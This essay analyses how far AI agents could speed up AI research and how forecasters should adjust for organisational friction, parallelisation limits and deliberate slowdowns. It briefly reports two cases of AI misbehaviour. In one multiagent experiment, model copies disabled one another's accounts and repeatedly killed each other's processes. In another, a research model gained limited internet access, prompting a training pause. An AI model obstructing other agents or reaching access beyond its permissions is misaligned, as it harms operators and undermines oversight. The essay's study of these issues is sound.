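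The conclusion depends only partly on how well the extra staff coordinate. If they are worth a 3.2-fold increase in labour and each researcher is 50 times faster, Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of about 16-fold, before counting the researchers' higher quality. If the extra staff added nothing, the speed-up would still be almost ninefold (50^0.55 = 8.6). However, the factor of 50 already accounts for AI researchers working around the clock and assumes that they coordinate better than humans do. The essay also assumes that they think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas. These assumptions remove some organisational friction from AutomatedCorp before the speed-up is calculated.

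### Why past trends cannot settle the value of λ

When algorithms improve at a steady rate, R^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant. Growth in research effort then exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. It follows that

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

A steady trend therefore gives only the ratio of the two exponents. For example, if A has doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort, two very different values of λ fit that history equally well.

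| | λ = 0.3, β = 0.21 | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of A per doubling of effort in the past | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pace if effort suddenly rises 50-fold | 3.2 times | 15.5 times |
| Change in each doubling time once AI does the research | 6 per cent shorter | 13 per cent shorter |

Forecasters who expect effort to keep growing as before can extend the historical trend without knowing λ, but those who expect AI agents to make effort jump need a value for λ, which the trend doesn't provide. Forethought deals with this by drawing r and the combined exponent separately in its simulations, so a high λ automatically comes with a high β.

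The ratio r also limits how much coordination costs can change these models' forecasts. If λ has always been low, β must have been low as well, so r stays the same. Progress would still accelerate once AI does the research, but the initial jump would be smaller and the acceleration more gradual. The outcome changes if λ falls as the number of researchers grows beyond anything in the historical record. Suppose λ was 0.7 and β was 0.5 in the past, and λ drops to 0.3 when large numbers of AI agents join the research. Then r falls from 1.4 to 0.6, and progress slows after the initial jump. Trammell argues that no constant λ can hold at every scale, because the tools available at any given time limit how much research effort a company can use at once.

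To measure λ directly, researchers need effort to change while A stays almost the same. Companies rarely provide a clean test, because they tend to hire researchers and buy chips at the same time, and to expand when they already expect progress. AI agents make a controlled experiment possible. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, and comparing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

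Suppose groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents all start from the same code, with the same compute per agent. If each fourfold increase in agents doubles the initial rate of improvement, λ is 0.5. A second test could estimate β by starting groups of 16 agents from increasingly efficient code. If the rate of improvement falls by 16 per cent each time the starting code is twice as efficient, β is 0.25. Repeating the first test with total compute fixed would show how much of the loss comes from a shortage of chips rather than from duplicated work. Trammell also suggests repeating the test with better coordination tools, to see whether more agents can then work together productively.

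Such an experiment would have to be short, because agents that run for long enough use up the easy improvements. A large group would use them up first, which would make λ look too low. Agents may also remember published improvements to NanoGPT from their training data, and if a single agent can recall most of them, large groups would look less useful. Even a clean result would apply only to one small problem that a computer can score, which is much easier to divide among agents than deciding which changes go into a frontier model.

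## Which frictions remain when AI agents do the work

A company still has meetings, approvals and review queues after it gives its engineers better AI tools. Handing whole projects to AI agents removes some of these frictions but adds new ones.

### Faster engineers in an unchanged organisation

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a job. If a share f of the work becomes S times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times faster. Suppose coding takes 40 of the 100 hours in a project, and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding now takes 4 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 64 hours, about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 60 hours, a speed-up of only about 1.7 times. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same limit to science, where AI speeds up thinking far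 more than it speeds up steps such as peer review.

The limit, 1/(1 − f), rises steeply as AI takes over the last tasks. It is 10 when AI does 90 per cent of the work and 100 when AI does 99 per cent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly finds, in a growth model, that if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, people eventually limit the pace of research however productive the AI becomes. In this model, more capable AI raises the limit, but research approaches it only if the company can also run more AI workers.

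Amdahl's law assumes that the team keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. It can underestimate the overall speedup, because a team that can produce code with little effort may automate its testing or try ideas that it would once have debated in meetings. It can also overestimate the speedup, because faster coding may create extra work for code reviewers.

### Why estimates of coding uplift range from 1.04 to 4

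Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. The lowest estimates come from a randomised trial. In a study that began in August 2025, 57 experienced open-source developers listed a total of more than 800 tasks they planned to do, and METR (2026) chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The ten developers who had taken part in an earlier trial needed 18 per cent less time with AI, making them 1.2 times as fast. The 47 newcomers needed 4 per cent less, a factor of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the data and found speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the task and the developer.

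METR thinks its estimates are too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some enthusiasts refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

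Surveys produce much higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers around March 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. But they thought it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. This is probably because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

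People also misjudge their own speed. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026, which METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people, gave an average productivity multiplier of 4. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objects that this number's meaning is unclear. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic could give up AI without loss if its technical staff worked four times as many hours. Greenblatt estimates a multiplier of 1.7 for research labour as a whole.

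| Source | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | Time spent on tasks chosen in advance, from August 2025 | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| METR's survey | Value of one's own work, March 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Greenblatt | All research labour at an AI company | 1.7 |
| METR's survey | Speed, March 2026 | 3 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Productivity, April 2026 | 4 |

Amdahl's law explains part of the gap. If Anthropic's staff were thinking mainly of coding, and coding takes half their time, then coding four times faster makes their work as a whole only 1.6 times faster, which is close to Greenblatt's figure. The tools also improved between the trial and the surveys. In late 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a productivity gain of 50 per cent, according to O'Reilly.

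Epoch AI avoided self-reports by studying 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It asked language models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of the days on which somebody contributed included work estimated at more than 24 hours in total, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The value of all research labour matters more than coding speed for forecasting the pace of research, so a factor of 1.4 to 2 is a better starting point for the first half of 2026 than 4.

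### People as the new queue

If AI raises the number of changes from 8 to 16 a week and the reviewer can check only 10, the backlog grows by 6 a week and reaches 60 after ten weeks. The company then has to find more reviewers, let AI do some of the checking, or check less carefully. Fletcher describes a similar effect in academic research in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, where AI moves every project forward by a step and creates a new bottleneck.

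Nobody seems to have published review times from a frontier AI company. Merged code at Anthropic has risen eightfold, and code is normally checked in some way before it is merged, so the pace of review there must have risen too. The figure doesn't show who does the checking or how carefully. Elsewhere, nearly half of the practitioners in the survey on technical debt reported poorer code review.

People also have to choose what the agents work on. Lambert writes that models still need experts to define their tasks, direct them and correct them, and that researchers are working harder than ever as a result. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at automated AI research. As long as that remains true, buying more agents cannot raise output much beyond what the available people can direct and check.

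### Old frictions in a new workforce

Agents need almost no onboarding. Trammell points out that new copies of a model don't need years of education, because they can start with the same knowledge as existing copies and share code and experiment logs. In Brooks's example, an experienced programmer spent a month training newcomers. A new agent needs only enough computing power to read the project's records, although on a long project these may be more than it can process at once.

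AI workers also don't resign to found competitors, though the people who direct them can still leave. Trammell says that, according to some growth models, not losing workers this way could greatly speed up technological development. However, the studies of non-compete agreements suggest a drawback, because agents that never change employers would not carry knowledge between companies.

Agents have no careers to protect, but they can still obstruct one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the others. With every model tested, the copies assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' processes.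 With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. The conflict came from the instructions, so company managers who give agents incompatible orders could cause the same trouble.

Correlated errors are a bigger problem among copies of one model than among people. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw. All ten will miss it about once in ten million times if their mistakes are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they are copies with the same blind spot. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave their branch of the code the same name. When researchers asked a swarm of agents to each make something impressive, more than half chose a compiler or a program for rendering images. Trammell suggests that a hundred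 Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Similar agents can also demand the same resource at once. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a limited system for running jobs sent it 2.4 million requests, and it accepted 117. A company whose agents competed for chips in this way would need some of the allocation rules that slow down its human researchers.

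Agents also do not reliably share information with one another. Anthropic gave each agent in a group of four a different set of facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four had in common pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

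### How to arrange a hundred agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of organising 100 agents on 12 tasks that a computer can score, such as speeding up code for AI chips and writing formal proofs. The agents had 12 hours and worked alone, in ten teams of ten, or in larger teams. Only the best result counted. Members of a team shared a forum and had no manager.

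Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. On all four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, the ten teams beat it by 8 to 30 per cent, and it did worse than a single team of 64. Copying a teammate's solution helps a small team but leads a large one to settle on a single approach. The results for large teams are less certain, because each size had only one to five runs per task and the forum listed only the newest and unread posts.

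Several small teams have an advantage partly because the best of their results can be chosen, whereas a single large team produces only one. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores μ + σa on average, where a is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1, which is 13 per cent more than the best of 100 single agents. The measured gain was 17 per cent.

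Teams performed worse when Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, a single agent that assigned the work and collected reports. On three tasks, these teams did worse than agents working alone, because the workers had to wait for the manager and learned of one another's findings only through it. Brooks saw the same weakness in strict hierarchies.

Much larger groups can do well if the work divides easily. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch, using only the documentation and what they could learn by running the originals. The agents claimed pieces of the work on a shared board, then wrote, tested and merged the code themselves. On five hard programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 20.7 with 8, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. On one of these programs, the document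 converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 with 128 and 55.1 with 1,024.

The time taken to reach a fixed result is easier to compare with the parallelisation exponent. On pandoc, 128 agents were passing more than 30 per cent of the tests at the 30-minute check, 32 agents at the 60-minute check and 8 agents at the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which implies λ of about 0.4. That happens to match the harsh penalty Greenblatt had heard of, but it is a very rough estimate from one program. The checks were far apart, and because agents started at 30-second intervals, only about 60 of the 128 were working after half an hour.

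A program such as pandoc has many separate features, so agents can work on different ones, whereas the agents in Wang and colleagues' tasks were all looking for a single best solution. The two studies also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

Agents' work is harder to combine when its parts depend on one another. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed changes, especially with the older models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged more, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

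### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a version that a computer can check, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. According to Anthropic, this version has 13 million lines of code in the proof language Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents produced about six billion output tokens. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to prioritise.

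The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Peng then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had built with colleagues. His research group at Columbia University, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents used the tree to see which theorems still needed proofs and to choose what to do next. They could also search plain-language descriptions of existing theorems, which helped them reuse work instead of repeating it.

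Mathematics is unusually well suited to this arrangement. Once an agent has stated a theorem precisely, others can use it without knowing how the proof works, so each theorem is a module of the kind Parnas recommended. Lean also checks every step, so nobody had to read the six billion tokens, which would take one person about 150 working years at 250 words a minute.

Few parts of AI research are as easy to check as the Fermat project's work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can complete software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's test suite if the results are easy and cheap to verify. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon is perhaps a third to a half of that on METR's suite. The Fermat project therefore shows how well agents can coordinate when they have a good plan and an automatic checker,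 but it is a poor guide to how fast they could develop a frontier model.

### The parallelisation ceiling

In growth models with a fixed λ, adding researchers can speed up research without limit. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast, and a company could do a year's research in about nine hours. Trammell considers this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

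Trammell therefore adds a parallelisation ceiling, the most research effort that a company can use productively at once with the tools of the day. Research effort beyond the ceiling adds nothing. In the growth equation, this means replacing R with the smaller of R and the ceiling, P:

g = c × min(R, P)^λ × A^(−β)

Serial time and coordination limit how much AI agents can speed up the work. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment finishes sooner only with better technology, such as faster chips. Coordination is a limit because a million AI researchers would need a million different things to do. Better tools raise the limit on speed. A good simulator, for example, would let the robot factory's engineers test many changes at the same time.

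Trammell thinks that companies have usually run short of researchers before reaching the ceiling, so past trends are weak evidence of how high it is. Replacing people with agents might raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. If the number of agents then keeps growing quickly, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the ceiling makes no difference, and progress accelerates whenever the standard models predict it will. If the ceiling rises more slowly than research effort but still fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates less. If the ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate.

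The table shows these cases with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for a company that has already reached the ceiling. Its number of chips is fixed, so research effort doubles whenever A doubles.

| Rise in the ceiling each time A doubles | Time for each doubling of A, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 13 per cent shorter |
| 1.8 times | 6 per cent shorter |
| 1.64 times | The same |
| 1.4 times | 12 per cent longer |

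Small differences in how fast the ceiling rises therefore decide whether progress speeds up or slows down. However, the ceiling limits the number of useful researchers, not their quality, and progress from better research taste does not need a larger team. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI's research taste with that of human experts and found that AI's taste was improving faster than forecasters had assumed. With the new estimate and one forecaster's settings, better taste alone makes progress accelerate in 88 per cent of the AI Futures model's simulations, up from 51 per cent.

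### Whether anyone has measured the ceiling

Nobody seems to have published quite the experiment that Trammell proposes, in which growing numbers of agents try to make NanoGPT cheaper to train. The closest is probably *AIRA_2* (2026), which varied both the number of AI research agents and the time they had. Its scores fit the formula

P = 100 × G/(G + 1), where G = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Here P is the score out of 100, N is the number of agents, t is the time, and α, β and γ are constants the researchers estimated (P and β have different meanings in the growth equation). If β were 1, doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 would raise G by 27 per cent, while doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise G by 10 per cent. This fits Trammell's view that no single exponent holds at every scale. But the researchers assumed diminishing returns when they chose the formula, before fitting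 it, so it cannot show what would happen with far more agents than they tested.

Experiments on training small language models have given mixed results on whether extra agents help. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. One of the seven was a recalibration of the starting point, and the teams' final error was only about 0.5 per cent lower than the single agent's best. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three tasks but not on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small chat model. Letting the agents communicate did not stop their progress from levelling off.

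Agents also tend to settle on one approach too soon. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 post-training a small model, and their version scored slightly higher than the developer's own. But they settled early on one recipe and rarely checked whether their data was correct. If larger groups do the same, much of the extra effort will go into variations on one idea.

These experiments used different problems and measures, so a forecaster cannot combine them into one estimate of λ. Most also increased computing with the number of agents, so they don't show the effect of the chip shortage that a real company would face. In *ENPIRE* (2026), for example, larger groups of agents found a successful way to control a robot much sooner, but each agent had its own robot to experiment on.

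### Will agents be easier to organise than people?

Optimists expect agents to coordinate far better than people, and Greenblatt and Lifland build this assumption into AutomatedCorp. The strongest evidence for it is how quickly newer models have improved at sharing code, settling conflicts and pooling what they know. Zhan and colleagues also found that agents developed useful ways of working that nobody had prescribed. Agents in groups of 128 chose reviewers with relevant experience, and several in the group of 1,024 specialised in merging other agents' code. One reader of Trammell's argument expects future agents to exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages, which would largely solve the coordination problem and leave serial time as the main limit.

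Lambert thinks integrating agents at scale may be harder than organising people. In that case, companies would spend rapidly growing amounts on AI labour while their models improved at a steady or falling rate. Lambert doesn't expect this, because AI is already helping to make models much cheaper to train and run, and these efficiency gains are easier to verify than the results of most AI research.

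The evidence so far supports the optimists on work that can be split into independent parts and checked automatically. It supports Lambert's concern on work where agents have to agree on one design, as they did in the fantasy game and would when choosing what goes into a frontier model. Coordination among agents has improved so much between model generations that forecasters should not treat the losses measured in 2026 as permanent. But better coordination will not shorten a three-month training run, and it will speed up human approvals only if companies hand some of them over to agents.

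## How to adjust a forecast for organisational frictions

Adding time to a forecast to allow for organisational frictions is usually a mistake. Every AI company loses research time to these frictions, so a trend drawn from real companies already includes the losses, and adding time for them counts them twice.

### The case against a general discount

Forecasts based on METR's time horizons, or on growth models fitted to the recent pace, already include ordinary friction and need no further deduction for it. Estimates that add up the time needed for each step usually leave it out. Suppose a forecaster lists the steps in developing a model, assumes that each goes smoothly, and gets seven months. That estimate omits time spent waiting for chips or approval, so it needs a correction. If the forecaster had started from the company's last three models, which took ten, eleven and ten months, the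 figures would already include those delays. Speed-ups measured on isolated tasks also need a correction, because they leave out the same delays.

Recent forecasts give little support to a general discount for organisational frictions, which would have made most of them less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress and finds that most were too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, as did the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, was a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40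 per cent at the end of 2025, and it had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

Todd attributes many of the personal misses to uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one turned out too low. But one episode of acceleration doesn't show that forecasts will always be too low, and most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

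### Plans, products and capabilities

Large projects tend to finish late, which is perhaps the most natural reason to want a discount. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the underlying error the planning fallacy in 1979. People predict how long a project will take by imagining how they will carry it out, and leave out most of what could go wrong.

Kahneman gives an example in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He was part of a team writing a school course on decision-making, and all its members, including an expert on curricula, guessed that they needed about two more years. When Kahneman asked the expert about similar teams, he recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the course.

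Reference-class forecasting corrects the error by using the record of similar projects instead of relying on the plan alone. Suppose a company plans to finish a model in 12 months. If half of similar models took at least 25 per cent longer than planned, and a fifth took at least 50 per cent longer, the median forecast is 15 months, with a one in five chance of 18 months or more.

This correction applies to plans, not to trends in AI capabilities. A trend consists of dates on which companies actually finished something, so it already reflects how long such work takes. Todd's results fit this distinction. Company leaders, whose forecasts are close to being plans, were the main group to expect too much, and they were only slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

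Frictions can also delay a product's release without delaying the underlying capability. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April after three months of testing. If later models need five months of testing, customers get each one two months later than they otherwise would. The company's own researchers can use each model as soon as it is finished, so the next generation need not be late. A forecaster should add the two months when estimating when customers can buy a capability, but not when estimating when it will first exist.

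Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with the first Mythos model. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

### Changes that justify an adjustment

Correcting a forecast for friction makes sense when the friction is about to change in a way that past data do not reflect. Some frictions grow with little warning as an organisation gets larger or works faster. For example, a company whose reviewers are almost fully occupied may slow down abruptly even though its progress has looked steady.

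Slower hiring is also a reason to forecast slower progress, because the company loses more output than it saves on coordination. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both staff and training compute to slow, and they treat this as a reason to expect slower progress, before counting AI's help with research.

Finally, a scenario may fall outside the range of past data. No company has yet run anything like 200,000 AI researchers as good as the best human ones, so there is no trend data on how well they would coordinate or how much of their work people could check. The forecaster then has to estimate friction directly. Friction may turn out lower than before, since agents need almost no onboarding, and the correction would then make the forecast date earlier.

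If the forecast is about the frontier rather than one company, a change in organisational frictions matters only when it affects most of the leading companies. Otherwise, a rival will usually make up for the company that falls behind.

### Leicht's argument that speed creates friction

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Anton Leicht gives a more general reason to expect friction to change, arguing that fast AI progress creates frictions that slow it down again. He was responding partly to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027.

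Leicht describes three such frictions: strain inside AI companies, a shortage of compute, and public backlash. He considers the strain inside companies the weakest. The compute available in 2027 depends mostly on decisions made years earlier, so if models become very useful, running them for customers will take chips away from developing new ones. Backlash depends on how quickly automation happens. Leicht contrasts the sudden automation of weaving, which led to violent uprisings, with the slower automation of farming, which gave people time to find other work.

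His argument about strain starts from the fact that AI developers sell their own products. When a release suddenly becomes popular, as OpenAI's image generator did in 2025, the company has to assign people and chips to serving customers, because it needs their money and interest to keep growing. Selling a popular product also takes a larger organisation than research does, and a different kind, with staff for reliability, marketing and legal questions, and managers to oversee them.

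Leicht's next premise is that companies organised around products are bad at innovation. He compares the Google of the 2020s with an effective start-up. He adds that becoming such a company does more damage when it happens fast, since enlarging a workforce slightly is much easier than multiplying it. In AI 2027, a company like OpenAI grows from a remarkable start-up into a world-defining enterprise in less than two years. The last premise is that progress needs new ideas as well as chips. For example, when larger pretraining runs ran into trouble, companies kept improving their models by having them use more computing to answer each question. If all these premises hold, faster deployment slows research.

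Leicht considers several ways the field could escape the strain. Smaller, research-focused companies might overtake the leaders, but the leaders have long-term contracts for scarce chips, places in the main software platforms and, he expects, favourable treatment from the US government. Separate businesses might take over deployment, but the developers want to sell complete products themselves. A government could nationalise the work and order the companies to focus on research, but he doubts this would make them more inventive.

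AI might also speed up research enough to outweigh all three frictions. Leicht doubted this because many groups with good engineers had made no major advances, which suggested that engineering labour was not the main constraint. He thought it more plausible that AI would relieve the bottlenecks themselves, for instance by improving chip manufacturing. He also did not expect companies to stop deploying their models and do only research, since investors would want to see results in the real economy.

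Events in 2026 count against the sceptical part of this argument. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September, so it was serving customers on a very large scale. Yet METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most here, so outsiders cannot check it. The strain may exist and have held back an even larger acceleration.

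A friction of Leicht's kind passes the test for double counting, because it grows when progress speeds up. Suppose AI would double the pace of research in a company without this friction, but in a company with it, every 10 per cent of speed above the old trend makes all the work take 5 per cent longer. The pace then settles at about 1.56 times the old one, where the work takes 28 per cent longer (2/1.28 = 1.56). The friction absorbs almost half of the gain, but it cannot push the pace below the old trend, because at that pace it adds no extra delay. The exception would be a company that builds a large bureaucracy during a boom and keeps it afterwards.

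Leicht compares his argument to Amontons' first law, which states that friction rises in proportion to load. A forecaster who accepts his argument should make a large correction to a forecast of explosive progress and almost none to a forecast of steady progress. Leicht does not recommend lengthening all forecasts by a fixed amount.

### How the AI Futures Project adjusts its forecasts

The members of the AI Futures Project share a model but make their own corrections to its results. In August 2026 they added a way of using coding uplift to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version, which subtracts 1 from the current uplift and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20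 at the Automated Coder. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The uplift figures describe engineers at working companies, so they already reflect ordinary friction. Halstead applied this reasoning to another possible bottleneck, how reliable AI's judgement is and how well it aligns with what people want. Weaknesses in both have kept uplift down so far, so the uplift trend should already include their effect. But the trend could slow if technical ability keeps improving faster than judgement and alignment, and cannot make up for their weaknesses. The same reasoning applies to reviews and approvals, which could slow the trend if they don't keep pace with technical ability.

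Halstead also set a six-month minimum for the takeoff after the Automated Coder in a quarter of the simulations. In those simulations, a two-month takeoff becomes six months and an 18-month takeoff stays the same, whereas a percentage increase would lengthen both. A minimum suits serial time, which matters most when everything else is fast. He also lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, to allow for unknown errors in the model.

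Lifland made a similar general correction and had some evidence for it. An earlier model had predicted a similar milestone for December 2028, but Lifland had chosen 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked better.

The group also checks its forecasts by grading AI 2027. For each quantitative prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February 2026 the overall figure was about 65 per cent. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would run from month 32 to month 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on which metrics the group used and how it combined them.

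The grade compares reality with one scenario and does not explain the difference, so it would be wrong to read the missing 10 to 30 per cent as organisational friction. It combines measures as different as revenue, benchmark scores and public attention to AI, and the largest error was in public attention. Coding uplift lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Todd also notes that AI 2027 described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later.

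The November update shows how quickly such a discount could have become outdated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, putting this measure five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

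All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simplest methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median is February 2027. The median is later if they also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because progress accelerates less sharply in the simulations that meet both conditions. The group describes its analysis as preliminary, and METR's findings at a single company influenced it most. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.4 than 2, much of the change since August would be unjustified.

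### Slowdowns by choice

A company can also slow down on purpose, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company also writes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough.

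Even if both pauses had stopped all of OpenAI's research, they would have caused a one-time delay of about 25 days in total. The rules can have a growing effect on a forecast, because a review recurs with every model. If a review adds two weeks to a generation that used to take 26 weeks, and the next generation cannot start until the review is over, progress slows by 7 per cent and a wait of 24 months becomes almost 26. If work on the next generation continues during the review, the rate of progress does not change.

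Forecasters should keep deliberate slowdowns separate from friction because such slowdowns depend on decisions. One incident can trigger a pause and executives can end it, so a company's past growth is weak evidence of how likely the next pause is. The AI Futures Project's documents once implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but its members had not thought much about them, and some had assumed that there would be none. In August the group decided to publish forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

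Readers should not move the dates earlier to remove ordinary frictions such as bureaucracy. Although that condition would exclude bureaucracy if read literally, the group's example of what it excludes is government intervention, and its data come from companies with ordinary frictions. The November forecasts use a clearer condition, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The condition also avoids circularity. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause, so a forecast that included the chance of a pause would depend partly on how many people the update persuaded.

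A reader who wants an unconditional forecast has to estimate the probability of a slowdown. The group's members give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If a reader starts from 50 per cent and sees a one in five chance of a slowdown that would cut that figure to 10 per cent, the overall probability is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 per cent.

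### A worked adjustment

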